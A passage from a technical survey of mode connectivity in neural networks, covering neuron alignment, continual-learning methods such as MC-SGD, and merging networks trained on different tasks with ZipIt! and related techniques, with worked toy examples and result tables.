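They can then adjust all of these transformations by gradient descent on the task loss. With these methods, they found the first low-barrier and zero-barrier lines between separately trained Vision Transformers, which classify images, and between separately trained GPT-2 language models.

In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) object that comparing heads by their products leaves the separate matrices inside each head unaligned. They first match the heads and then look for the best transformation within each matched pair. In tests where they re-initialised and retrained only the first attention layer, this reduced the barrier to about 7–11% of its unaligned size, compared with 41–96% when they only matched the heads.

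The available transformations depend on how the model represents word positions. Most current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Because this rotation comes between Q and K, a change to K can cancel a change to Q only if the matrices used commute with the rotation. For a head of size 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in the transformation from 4,096 to 64, so each model has fewer equivalent versions to search.

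When Tran and colleagues re-initialised and trained the whole model, the loss stayed flat along the line only on small datasets. Barriers remained on ImageNet and on three large text collections, WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word, whichever head orders and random seeds they tried. They conclude that connectivity is consistent in models that only encode their input and may fail in models that generate text, but the Vision Transformers that failed on ImageNet are of the first kind. Tran and colleagues align only the heads, the matrices inside them and the feed-forward units, while Theus and colleagues also rotate the residual stream, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

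### How far the conjecture holds

The weak version has strong support for wide image classifiers trained on the same data. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to networks that send each input to a few specialised sub-networks, and finds straight low-loss paths there too. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* adds support from models in which some of each neuron's weights are fixed in advance, so that no two neurons are interchangeable. Separately trained models of this kind connect without alignment.

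The conjecture has less support for networks of ordinary width on hard data, where the best methods still leave barriers and the smaller barriers usually depend on rescaling. Width alone may even remove much of the barrier without any reordering, as the plain averages in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* suggest. A failed search cannot refute the conjecture, because there are too many orders to check and nobody can certify that a given alignment is the best one. Tran and colleagues add that the full set of symmetries is unknown for most deep models.

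### Aligned neurons, different tasks

Proving the conjecture would not solve the two-task problem, because the conjecture is about networks trained on the same task. Matching units makes sense when both networks have learned similar features. Networks trained on different tasks may share few features, but the matching methods still pair every unit in one network with a unit in the other.

A small example shows the harm this can do. The inputs are two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Task 1 is to return x₁ and task 2 is to return x₂. Each network has four hidden units but needs only two. The task 1 network uses ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), and the task 2 network uses ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The other two units in each network have all their weights at zero. Each task keeps its own output head, reordered to match its units.

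If we pair the working units of one network with the idle units of the other, the averaged body contains all four working units at half strength, and doubling the heads' weights lets the network solve both tasks perfectly. If we pair working units with working units, the averaged body depends on only one mixture of the inputs, either (x₁ + x₂)/2 or (x₁ − x₂)/2, and the loss is ½ on both tasks.

Weight matching cannot distinguish between these pairings, because the two networks' weights don't overlap and every order scores zero. Activation matching leads to the wrong pairing. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two working units always have a positive score, about 0.16 per pair for normally distributed inputs, while a working unit and an idle one score zero. Both methods match similar units, but here the joint network depends on keeping dissimilar units apart.

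The experiments on split data test a milder conflict than two separate tasks. Ainsworth and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, training one network on 80% of the images from the first fifty classes and 20% from the rest, and the other on the remaining images. After weight matching, some networks on the straight line between them had a lower loss on the full test set than either original, but not a higher accuracy, and they did not match a network trained on all the data. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with REPAIR and standard BatchNorm networks, and lowered the best test loss from 1.73 to 1.30. Both networks were trained on images from all hundred classes, so they were likely to learn many of the same features.

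Networks with less in common need either a method that can leave some units unpaired, such as ZipIt!, or a target that already handles both tasks, as when Sinkhorn Re-Basin, a differentiable form of matching, is used for continual learning. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model need little or no matching. Crisostomi attributes the difficulty of combining them to interference, where the weight changes made for one task damage the other.

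## Joining a task 1 network to a task 2 network through one that does both

Reordering neurons helps only if the straight line between two networks passes near a network that does both tasks, and for different tasks it may not. One can instead find the joint network first and draw a straight line to it from each of the two networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues did this in the rotated-digits experiment described at the end of the first section. They then used the result to develop a training method that needs only a few examples of the old task.

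### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, only one task's data is available at a time. Ordinary gradient descent does nothing to preserve performance on earlier tasks, and the network usually loses the ability to do them. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

A network can forget task 1 while training on task 2 even when a network that does both exists. Suppose the loss is x² on task 1 and (x + y − 2)² on task 2, and training on task 1 ends at (0, 0). Gradient descent on task 2 then changes x and y by equal amounts, so it ends at (1, 1), where the task 2 loss is 0 but the task 1 loss has risen from 0 to 1. Training on task 2 alone does not reach (0, 2), where both losses are 0.

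Current language models still forget. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites evidence that they forget more the farther new training moves their weights. In its own experiments, when models no longer answered a question correctly, the probabilities they gave to the answer sometimes still showed a trace of the lost fact.

Distance is a poor guide to forgetting when networks are trained in different ways. In the example, the forgetful network (1, 1) is 1.4 away from the start and the joint network (0, 2) is 2 away. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the same in real networks. After five tasks, the network trained on them in sequence was closer to the task 1 network than the jointly trained one, but had forgotten much of task 1. A standard measure of how similarly two networks represent the same images was no better at distinguishing the two.

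### Three networks from one start

The experiment on two tasks has three training runs.

1. Train a network on task 1. Call the result ŵ₁.
2. Start from ŵ₁ and train on task 2 alone. Call the result ŵ₂.
3. Start from ŵ₁ again and train on the data of both tasks. Call the result w₂*.

Joint training normally starts from random weights. Starting it from ŵ₁ gives all three networks a common training history, which makes straight low-loss lines likely. For a longer series of tasks, joint training adds one dataset at a time, so each new joint network starts from the previous one.

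Mirzadeh and colleagues rotated the digits by a further 22.5 degrees for each task and left the training settings untuned to make forgetting severe. The task 1 loss still stayed low along the line from ŵ₁ to w₂*, as did the task 2 loss along the line from ŵ₂ to w₂*. The task 1 loss rose along the line from ŵ₁ to ŵ₂. For the first two rotated-digit tasks, this rise is visible only in an enlarged plot, but it is clear for networks trained on more tasks.

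### Leaving task 1 in a flat direction

Curvature helps to explain why one route away from ŵ₁ is safe and another is not. Let H₁ be the matrix of second derivatives of the task 1 loss at ŵ₁, called the Hessian. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. At ŵ₁ the gradient is close to zero, so the damage from moving to ŵ₂ is approximately

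L₁(ŵ₂) − L₁(ŵ₁) ≈ ½ (ŵ₂ − ŵ₁)ᵀ H₁ (ŵ₂ − ŵ₁) ≤ ½ λ ‖ŵ₂ − ŵ₁‖²,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue. The right-hand side depends only on distance, and the middle expression also depends on direction. For the loss x², the curvature is 2 along x and 0 along y. The formula gives a damage of 1 for the move to (1, 1) and 0 for the longer move to (0, 2).

For the rotated digits, Mirzadeh and colleagues computed the 50 largest eigenvalues at ŵ₁ and the angles between their eigenvectors and the two routes. With five passes over the data per task, the route from ŵ₁ to ŵ₂ lay partly in these steep directions, while the route to w₂* was almost at right angles to all of them. The result for w₂* is weak evidence on its own, because a random direction in a space of tens of thousands of dimensions is also almost at right angles to any 50 chosen directions. The difference between the two routes is more informative.

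The contrast disappeared with 20 passes per task. Both routes started from ŵ₁ in flat directions, but ŵ₂ still forgot task 1. Starting in a flat direction is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, because the curvature can change along the route. For example, the loss y⁴ has zero curvature at y = 0 and is only 0.0001 at y = 0.1, but it reaches 1 at y = 1. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the joint networks lie within a region around ŵ₁ where the quadratic approximation still holds, and that ŵ₂ lies outside it.

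### Training the bend

MC-SGD, short for Mode Connectivity SGD, looks directly for the network where two such lines meet. It keeps ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ fixed and minimises over w the quantity

∫₀¹ [ L₁(ŵ₁ + α(w − ŵ₁)) + L₂(ŵ₂ + α(w − ŵ₂)) ] dα.

The first term is the average task 1 loss on the line from ŵ₁ to w, and the second is the average task 2 loss on the line from ŵ₂ to w. Together the lines make a path with one bend, at w, like the chain that Garipov and colleagues trained for a single task. Here each leg has its own loss, as on the bent path in the first section, so w is a joint network if the loss is low along both legs.

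In the two-valley example of the first section, L₁ = x², L₂ = (y − 1)², ŵ₁ = (0, 0) and ŵ₂ = (1, 1). For w = (x, y), the point at position α on the first leg is (αx, αy), where the task 1 loss is α²x². Its average over α is x²/3. On the second leg, the second coordinate is 1 + α(y − 1), so the task 2 loss is α²(y − 1)², with average (y − 1)²/3. The objective is therefore

(x² + (y − 1)²)/3,

and its minimum is at (0, 1), the joint network.

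Joint training has the same minimum here, so this example doesn't show what the lines add. They matter when several networks can do both tasks. Let the weights be a and b, the task 1 loss (ab − 1)², the task 2 loss (a² − 4)², and ŵ₁ = (1, 1). Both (2, ½) and (−2, −½) have zero loss on both tasks. The average task 1 loss on the line from ŵ₁ is 0.008 for (2, ½) and 0.68 for (−2, −½), so the objective is lower for the one in the same valley as ŵ₁. Staying close to that valley is useful when there is little task 1 data left to measure the loss.

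In practice, MC-SGD replaces the integral with a sum over five equally spaced points on each line. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 points and found that five were enough. MC-SGD computes the gradient of the loss at each point and adds it to the update of w. By the chain rule, the gradient at position α should be multiplied by α. The function in the paper's appendix omits this factor, which gives the points near the old networks more weight than the formula does.

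The task 1 data are no longer available when training on task 2 starts, so MC-SGD estimates L₁ from a small replay memory, a set of stored examples from earlier tasks. For a long series of tasks, drawing a line to every earlier network would become expensive. The version for many tasks uses only two lines at each step:

1. Start from w̄ₜ₋₁, the network that handles all tasks so far, and train on task t alone to get ŵₜ.
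2. Find the w that minimises the replay loss on the line from w̄ₜ₋₁ to w plus the task t loss on the line from ŵₜ to w.
3. Use this w as w̄ₜ, and add a few examples of task t to the memory.

### Twenty tasks in a row

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on three series of 20 tasks. In Permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels of the digit images in its own fixed way. In Rotated MNIST, each task rotates the digits by its own angle. In Split CIFAR-100, each task has five classes. They trained for one pass over each task's data, except for five passes on the first CIFAR task, and kept one example per class per task in memory. The table gives the average accuracy over all 20 tasks at the end of training, in percent.

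| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 44.4 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Replay with the same memory size (ER-Reservoir) | 72.4 | 69.2 | 46.9 |
| Stable SGD | 80.1 | 70.8 | 59.9 |
| MC-SGD | 85.3 | 82.3 | 63.3 |
| Joint training | 89.5 | 89.8 | 68.8 |

MC-SGD comes within 4 to 8 points of joint training. Its lead over Stable SGD, the strongest baseline, is large on Rotated MNIST but only 3.4 points on Split CIFAR-100, where each method has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Stable SGD is earlier work by some of the same researchers. It stores no old examples and relies on a decaying learning rate, small batches and dropout. MC-SGD trains each ŵₜ with the same settings, so some of its advantage over ordinary replay probably comes from those settings rather than the linear paths.

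Task 1 loss was nearly flat along the lines from ŵ₁ to later MC-SGD networks, even for the network that had learned all 20 tasks. MC-SGD also stayed ahead in a run of 50 Permuted MNIST tasks with a wider network and a proportionally larger memory.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Guerrero Peña, Rapela Medeiros and colleagues tried to add MC-SGD and Stable SGD to Avalanche, a public library for continual learning, for *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*. Their results differed so much from the published ones that they left both methods out of their comparison. They mention another group that had difficulty adapting MC-SGD to new conditions. They also object to the amount of computation MC-SGD needs, because every new task requires a separate network and then a merging step. Mirzadeh and colleagues published five complete runs on Rotated MNIST that others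 can execute, so the doubt is mainly about other set-ups.

### What breaks the straight lines

The connection depends on conditions that Mirzadeh and colleagues removed one at a time. When the joint network for Split CIFAR-100 started from different random weights instead of ŵ₁, a region of high loss separated it from ŵ₁. They report that on MNIST tasks, loss stays low along the line between the two networks even with different starting weights. This is consistent with the splitting experiment of Frankle and colleagues, in which small digit networks connected easily.

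The tasks must also have something in common. To test this, the group used MNIST as task 1 and Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, as task 2. They added random noise to the clothing pictures or replaced some of their labels with random ones. The more they corrupted the data, the higher the task 2 loss rose between ŵ₂ and w₂*. Noise and false labels leave less structure for the two tasks to share, so a good solution for task 2 is less likely to lie close to a good one for task 1.

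In the third test, they removed some of the ten classes from the task 1 data used for joint training. The task 1 loss then rose along the line from ŵ₁ to w₂*. This is less surprising, because the network was trained jointly on only part of task 1 and had probably forgotten the missing classes. But the test matters for MC-SGD, which uses its memory in place of the old data, because a class missing from the memory may be forgotten in the same way.

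### Why not train on both datasets

Anyone who holds both datasets could train one network on them and ignore the paths. This objection holds for the experiment with w₂*, because w₂* itself comes from joint training. The experiment does show that a joint network exists close enough to ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ for straight low-loss paths to connect it to both. Joint training has the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks, so it's the better choice whenever it is possible.

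Joint training on both tasks is not always possible. Old data may be gone, and Lin, Chu and Lai (2021), in *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning*, point out that keeping them is illegal in some applications. MC-SGD needs only one stored image per class, whereas CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. Repeated joint training is also expensive. If 20 tasks arrive one at a time and the network is retrained on all the data so far after each arrival, it goes through 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 task datasets instead of 20. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in incremental learning research*, list the time and money this takes and the carbon it emits.

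The objection is stronger when storage is cheap. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) studies continual learning with plenty of memory for old examples. Its method keeps a running average of the weights while training on old and new data together, and the paper reports that the average works best when the memory is large. Training on the mixed data moves the weights between several low-loss regions, and averaging them gives a flatter point. The method has no separate task network to connect, so it is closer to joint training than to a path between two networks.

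MC-SGD, as published, does not help with two finished networks from different random starts, because it assumes that training on task 2 began from the task 1 network.

Ordinary replay reaches a similar solution. According to *Rehearsal revealed* (2021), a network that trains on task 2 with stored task 1 examples first heads toward the solution for task 2 alone, then turns aside at a ridge of high task 1 loss and stays inside the low-loss region of task 1. Unlike ordinary replay, MC-SGD also requires the loss to be low along the path to the new network, not only at the end.

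### A linear connector without stored examples

Lin and colleagues store no old examples. They make two copies of the current network, which handles all tasks so far, and train one to preserve performance on the old tasks and the other to learn the new one. The final network is a weighted average of the two.

The protected network changes only in directions that leave its features on the old data unchanged. If x is an old input to a layer with weight matrix W, the output is xW, and a change ΔW has no effect on it when xΔW = 0. For example, if the second feature was always zero in the old data, the weights that multiply it can change freely. To find all such directions, the method keeps the covariance matrix of the old features, which summarizes the data without storing any images. It then removes from each gradient step every part that would affect old outputs. This technique, Adam-NSCL,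 predates the connector. Networks trained with it retain old tasks well but learn new ones poorly, because few directions remain free.

The second network trains on the new task without this restriction. A penalty keeps its features close to those of the old network on the new images, so that the two networks do not drift far apart. After task t, the merged network is

((t − 1)/t) × protected network + (1/t) × new network.

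The weights come from minimising an upper bound on the total loss. If each network is optimal for its task, the quadratic approximation bounds the total loss at a point W by the networks' own losses plus ½λ times the sum of the squared distances from W to each network. The plain average of all the networks minimises this bound, and the protected network is treated as the average of the t − 1 earlier ones.

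The bound treats every direction as if it were the steepest. In the two-valley example, it leads to the midpoint (½, ½), where the total loss is ½, although the loss is zero at (0, 1). In the example with the losses x² and (x + y − 2)², the protected network can move only along y, so it reaches the joint network (0, 2) without averaging. Averaging it with the new network (1, 1) gives (½, 1½) and raises the task 1 loss to ¼. Averaging therefore helps only when the restriction blocks a change the new task needs.

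In real networks it often does. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the connector reached 79.8% average accuracy and Adam-NSCL 73.8%. The connector's accuracy on the newest task was 8.1 points below that of a reference network trained on all the data so far, compared with 14.5 points below for Adam-NSCL. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, split into 25 tasks, the connector reached 64.6% and Adam-NSCL 58.3%. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, the connector was again more accurate but forgot somewhat more than Adam-NSCL. These figures are not comparable with those for MC-SGD, since Lin and colleagues used a larger network and 80 passes over each task. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the two networks.

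### Curved paths when one head serves all classes

All these CIFAR experiments give each task its own output head, whereas in class-incremental learning one classifier must choose among all the classes seen so far. In this setting, Wen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity for Class Incremental Learning*, found a ridge of high loss on the straight line between consecutive networks, even with a strong method against forgetting.

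A curved path with a switching point avoids the ridge. Training lowers the loss on the old tasks along the part from the old network to the switching point, and the loss on the new task along the part from there to the new network. MC-SGD divides the path the same way, but here neither part has to be straight.

A bend with its own setting for every weight, like the one in MC-SGD, requires millions of trainable numbers. Wen and colleagues train far fewer by mixing the two end networks in proportions that vary along the path, with separate proportions for each of L parts of the network. Each proportion is the straight line's 1 − λ or λ plus a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves, and only the coefficients of these waves are trained. The coefficients in each row of their table must add up to zero to keep the path attached to both ends, so each update uses the row's gradient minus that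 gradient's average. In the two-valley example, separate proportions for x and y are enough to reach the joint network, because (0, 1) takes x from the first network and y from the second.

The last step averages many networks from a thin tube around the switching point, and the average becomes the starting point for the next task. Training adds random sideways steps to the path to keep the loss low throughout the tube, which makes the averaging safe. The technique, called EOPC, improved the results of existing methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by 0.3 to 5.1 points when added to them.

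Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Oracle Gap*, tested whether the straight low-loss paths that Mirzadeh and colleagues found also exist for methods with built-in protection against forgetting. They trained two versions of each method, an ordinary one with 20 stored images per class and an "oracle" with all the old data. Accuracy on the old classes held steady along the line from the old network to the oracle, but dropped sharply along the line to the ordinary version. So the finding extends from plain gradient descent to these methods.

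Their own method uses this to correct the network during training. Every few passes over the data, it shrinks the change made to each weight since the last task by the factor

(F_old + F_new) / (2F_old + F_new),

where F_old and F_new estimate how strongly the old tasks and the new task depend on that weight. A weight that the old tasks do not use keeps its whole change. A weight that only the old tasks use loses half of it. In the two-valley example, the first correction takes (1, 1) to (½, 1) and the second takes it to (¼, 1). Because the task 2 loss does not depend on x, training never pushes x back, and the network approaches the joint network at (0, 1).

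The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent. Training begins with 50 classes, and the other 50 arrive in 5 or 25 steps. PODNet is a standard method that uses stored examples. CoFiMA and MagMax merge the networks only after training.

| Method | 5 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PODNet | 54.5 | 50.7 |
| EOPC | 55.7 | 51.2 |
| PODNet with the correction | 56.6 | 53.4 |
| CoFiMA | 7.7 | 1.8 |
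| MagMax | 3.7 | 5.2 |

The gains over PODNet are only 2 to 3 points, but the two methods that merge afterwards, which also store no old examples, fail almost completely when the networks start from random weights. Starting from a large pretrained network, with the classes added in equal groups over five tasks, CoFiMA reached 75.3% and MagMax 70.7%.

### A line from a network to its own reordered copy

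Guerrero Peña and colleagues draw the line from the current network to a copy of itself with the neurons reordered, rather than to a separate network for the new task. Both ends compute the same function, so both are good at the old tasks. The method searches for an order that makes the middle of the line good at the new task.

The search needs an order that can change gradually, unlike a list of swaps. The Sinkhorn operator produces one from a table of scores. It exponentiates each score, then alternately divides the rows and columns by their sums until every row and column adds up to 1. For example, the rows 1, 0 and 0, 1 become 0.73, 0.27 and 0.27, 0.73, a soft version of "keep the order". Larger differences between the scores bring the entries closer to 0 and 1. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the scores for any differentiable loss.

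For continual learning, the method minimises

C((θ + π(θ))/2 + δ) + β‖δ‖²,

where θ is the current network, π(θ) its reordered copy, C the loss and δ a small correction to the weights. Networks on the line alone would not learn the new task well enough, and the penalty on δ keeps the result near the line. The final network is (1 − α)θ + απ(θ) + δ. Guerrero Peña and colleagues chose α = 0.8, which favours the old tasks more than the midpoint would. Since Sharma and colleagues found that the line between two reordered copies usually crosses a high barrier, nothing guarantees that the old tasks survive in the middle. The loss C therefore also includes stored examples of the old tasks, five per class.

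After 20 tasks, the method reached 78.1% accuracy on Rotated MNIST, compared with 90.8% for joint training and 46.3% for plain sequential training. On Split CIFAR-100 it reached 51.3%, compared with 60.5% for joint training and 35.4% for sequential training. The older method EWC, which discourages changes to important weights, reached 50.5% on Split CIFAR-100 but forgot much more. The CIFAR result is also weak evidence that reordering helps, because the method reordered only fully connected layers, which hold very few of a ResNet-18's weights. The gap to joint training is larger than in the published MC-SGD results, even though this method used a larger memory.

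### Paths and averages since 2022

Several later methods keep consecutive networks connected and then pick a point on the line between them. *Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (2022) enforces the connection during training. Accuracy varied by about 1% along the line between its second and third networks, and dropped by more than 2% for variants without the constraint. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested the lines between consecutive networks for four older methods and found points with higher overall accuracy than either end.

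*FreeMOCA* (2026), a system for analysing malicious code, interpolates between consecutive networks without stored examples. Its theory bounds the loss on the line between them by the interpolated loss plus a term that grows with the squared distance between the networks. The bound covers only the new task's loss, so it doesn't guarantee that performance on older tasks is preserved.

Averaging can also happen within a training run. *Forget About It* (2025) fine-tuned language models first on mathematics and then on law or programming, repeatedly interpolating between weights from the same run without reusing old examples. On the 14-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B, simple averaging gave higher final accuracy on average than more complicated methods.

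The closest recent relative of the curved path is ODE-M, from Lin and Kang (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging*. It merges networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model as they arrive, and it walks from the merged network θ₀ toward the incoming network θ₁:

1. At time t, take the direction straight to the target, (θ₁ − θ)/(1 − t).
2. Compute the loss gradient on 1,024 stored examples.
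3. If the direction goes uphill, shrink the part along the gradient so that the loss rises no faster than the difference between the two end losses allows.
4. Take a small step, and repeat.
5. When merging the k-th network, stop at t = 1/k, so that each task gets an equal share.

The walk limits how high the loss climbs but does not search for a joint network. In the two-valley example, moving from (0, 0) toward (1, 1) never breaks the limit before t = ½, whether the stored examples come from task 1 or from both tasks. So the walk stops at the midpoint (½, ½), the same point that plain averaging gives.

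Lin and Kang tested ODE-M on CLIP, a family of pretrained networks that match images with text. With the smallest version, ODE-M averaged 79.6% over eight image tasks, 74.1% over 14 and 67.1% over 20. The best rival merging method averaged 75.5%, 71.9% and 65.7%, while using a separate network for each task gave about 90%. Plain fine-tuning on one task after another reached 79.8% over eight tasks, slightly more than ODE-M, but fell to 62.6% over 20.

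## Merging networks trained from scratch on different tasks

MC-SGD and its relatives train the task 2 network starting from the task 1 network, so they don't help merge two finished networks that began from unrelated random weights, such as one that identifies dog breeds and one that identifies birds. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, try to merge such pairs without further training.

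In a plot of the loss on each task around two networks, A and B, trained on different halves of the CIFAR-100 classes, each network lies in a low-loss region for its own task and outside the one for the other task. Reordering B's neurons does not change its function, so B still does well only on task 2. The line from A to the reordered B can therefore miss the low-loss regions of both tasks, as the line does in the two-valley example of the first section.

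Reordering also pairs every unit of one network with a unit of the other, even when the dog network has no unit like the bird network's beak unit. If the bird network has two units that respond to beaks in nearly the same way, ZipIt! can merge them with each other, which leaves room for a feature that only the dog network has.

### Zipping one layer

ZipIt! goes through the layers one at a time. If layer i has n features in each network, the steps are:

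1. Run a small set of unlabelled images through both networks, and put A's n features and B's n features into one list of 2n.
2. Compute the correlation between every two features in the list, including two from the same network.
3. Pair the two most correlated features, remove them from the list, and repeat until there are n pairs.
4. Average each pair. This amounts to multiplying the list by a merge matrix M with n rows and 2n columns, where each row has ½ in the two columns of its pair and zeros elsewhere.
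5. Give each merged feature back to both members of its pair, because the next layers of A and B still expect their own features. The unmerge matrix U = 2Mᵀ does this.
6. Split M and U into a half for A and a half for B, and build them into the weights:

Wᵢ* = Mᵢᴬ Wᵢᴬ Uᵢ₋₁ᴬ + Mᵢᴮ Wᵢᴮ Uᵢ₋₁ᴮ.

If step 3 allows only pairs with one feature from each network, this is the same reordering and averaging as in Git Re-Basin.

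For a small example, suppose that task 1 is to return ReLU(x₁) and task 2 is to return ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent. Both hidden units of network A compute ReLU(x₁), and its head averages them. Network B does the same with x₂. The correlation is 1 within each network and 0 between them, so ZipIt! pairs A's two units with each other and B's two units with each other. The matrices are

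M = [½ ½ 0 0; 0 0 ½ ½] and U = [1 0; 1 0; 0 1; 0 1],

with semicolons between the rows. A's input weights are [1 0; 1 0] and B's are [0 1; 0 1], so the formula gives the merged weights [1 0; 0 1]. One merged unit computes ReLU(x₁) and the other ReLU(x₂). Multiplying A's head (½, ½) by A's half of U gives (1, 0), and B's head becomes (0, 1). Both tasks are solved perfectly.

Reordering alone would pair each unit of A with a unit of B, and both merged units would compute ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2). For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the merged network would return 0 on task 1 instead of the correct answer, 1.

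The zipped network in this example is also the bend in a low-loss path from A to B. Starting from A, we can move all the weight of the task 1 head onto the first unit, then turn the second unit's input weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Task 1 stays perfect throughout, and the body is now the merged one. The task 2 head then uses only the second unit, so the first unit's input weights can also turn to (0, 1) while task 2 stays perfect, which gives the body of B.

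The procedure loses accuracy on real networks because paired features are never identical. It also averages the weights before the ReLU, while step 4 describes an average taken after the ReLU. This difference adds the ReLU error described in the section on reordering.

The matching needs little compute or data. In a CIFAR-10 test, the greedy pairing in step 3 took about a second and gave 79.0% accuracy, while an optimal pairing took 11 minutes and gave 79.6%. About 100 images were enough to estimate the correlations for CIFAR-100, and 640 for ImageNet.

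### Redundant features

Stoica and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about random networks that have one hidden layer of h units and d inputs. It extends the theorem of Entezari and colleagues, whose bound for reordering alone is about h^(−1/(2d+4)). Let Γ be the share of units that one can remove from a network without changing its function, taking the smaller share of the two networks. If merging within a network is allowed, the bound becomes

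(h / (1 − 2Γ))^(−1/(2d+4)) when Γ is below ½, and 0 when Γ is at least ½.

The bound is zero in the second case because A's useful units can all be matched with superfluous units of B, and B's useful units with superfluous units of A. The proof by Kuditipudi and colleagues combines two half-networks into one body in the same way.

The theorem gives little support for merging real networks. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, a redundancy of 40% lowers the bound by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of the benefit comes abruptly when Γ reaches ½. The random networks in the theorem would also have no redundancy, because weights drawn at random from a continuous range contain no exact copies.

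On CIFAR-100, ZipIt! and reordering did equally well when the networks were less than four times the standard width. As the networks widened further, ZipIt! approached the accuracy of running both originals, about 75%, while reordering levelled off at around 45%. ZipIt! did best when it was allowed to make more than 80% of its merges within a single network. On ImageNet, changing this limit made no difference, which suggests that a standard ResNet-50 has few redundant units there.

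### Stopping before the last layer

Networks trained on different tasks become less alike with depth. In the CIFAR-100 networks, the average correlation between matched features was 0.50 after layer 7, 0.37 after layer 13 and 0.27 after layer 19 of 20. Partial zipping therefore merges only the early layers. Where merging stops, the matrix U translates the merged features back for each network, and the remaining layers of A and B stay separate as two large heads. After the shared layers, only one head has to run if the user knows the task, but both have to run if not.

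Stoica and colleagues tested the method on networks trained from different starting weights, each on half of the classes in a dataset. The table gives the percentage accuracy over all the classes, measured without telling the network which half an image comes from. The ensemble runs both original networks and combines their outputs. Compute is relative to one original network and is 1× where the table gives no figure.

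| Network | CIFAR-10, 5 + 5 classes | CIFAR-100, 50 + 50 | ImageNet, 200 + 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two originals | 48.4 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Plain average | 43.0 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Git Re-Basin | 46.2 | 40.9 | 3.1 |
| Reordering by correlation | 58.4 | 42.8 | 8.6 |
| ZipIt!, all layers | 79.1 | 54.9 | 8.6 |
| ZipIt!, 13 of 20 or 22 of 50 layers | 83.8 (1.3×) | 70.2 (1.3×) | 55.8 (1.6×) |
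| ZipIt!, 10 of 50 layers | – | – | 60.9 (1.8×) |
| Ensemble | 87.4 (2×) | 73.5 (2×) | 63.3 (2×) |

Each original network was trained on only half of the classes, so it cannot score above 50% on the full set. On ImageNet, every fully merged network scores far lower than one of the originals alone.

The CIFAR results depend on an unusual training method in which both networks learned to output CLIP's text encoding of each class name, so their outputs shared a common space. With ordinary class labels and networks 16 times the standard width, the fully zipped CIFAR-100 network reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for an original network and 60.5% for the ensemble. Zipping only 7 of the 20 layers raised accuracy to 47.0%, but required 1.7 times the compute of one network.

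ZipIt! reports in its abstract an improvement of "20-60%" over earlier work, meaning percentage points of accuracy over methods that reorder neurons. The compared networks often differ in size. The largest gain in the paper's table is 57.8 points on ImageNet, from 3.1% for Git Re-Basin to 60.9% for ZipIt!, but that ZipIt! network needs 1.8 times the compute. At equal compute, ZipIt! is more accurate than correlation-based reordering by 20.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.1 points on CIFAR-100, but no more accurate on ImageNet.

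### Separate datasets

Stoica and colleagues also merged ResNet-50 networks trained on four unrelated datasets: Stanford Dogs, Oxford Pets, and two sets of bird photographs, CUB200 and NABirds. Each network keeps its own output head, and the test uses the head for each image's dataset. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Network | Merging two | Compute | Merging all four | Compute |
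|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 11.3 | 1× | 1.2 | 1× |
| Reordering by correlation | 35.7 | 1× | 15.3 | 1× |
| ZipIt!, 49 of 50 layers | 37.1 | 1× | 16.8 | 1× |
| ZipIt!, 22 of 50 layers | 62.4 | 1.6× | 45.5 | 2.7× |
| ZipIt!, 10 of 50 layers | 68.7 | 1.8× | 65.3 | 3.4× |
| Separate originals | 75.5 | 2× | 75.5 | 4× |

The row with 49 layers matches the set-up from the first section, one shared body with a small head per task. This merged network loses half of the originals' accuracy. When the merged network uses nearly as much compute as separate networks, the accuracy drop shrinks to 7 points for two networks and 10 for four.

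Another test merged two networks with different kinds of output, an ImageNet classifier and the body of a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Merging 22 layers lowered classification accuracy from 77.8% to 60.9% and the overlap score for the pixel labels from 76.8 to 64.4. Merging 49 layers lowered them to 23.1% and 6.0.

### Solving for the merged weights

Averaging is a crude way to choose the merged weights. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *PLeaS*, use a layer's features to solve for them. They first reorder B's units to match A's, with a permutation P for each layer. Let Z_A and Z_B be the features entering a layer, Z′_A and Z′_B those entering the next one, and P′ the next layer's permutation. The merged weights W then minimise

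‖(Z_A + PZ_B)W − (Z′_A + P′Z′_B)‖².

The merged layer takes the sum of the two networks' features as input, and its output should match the sum of their next-layer features as closely as possible.

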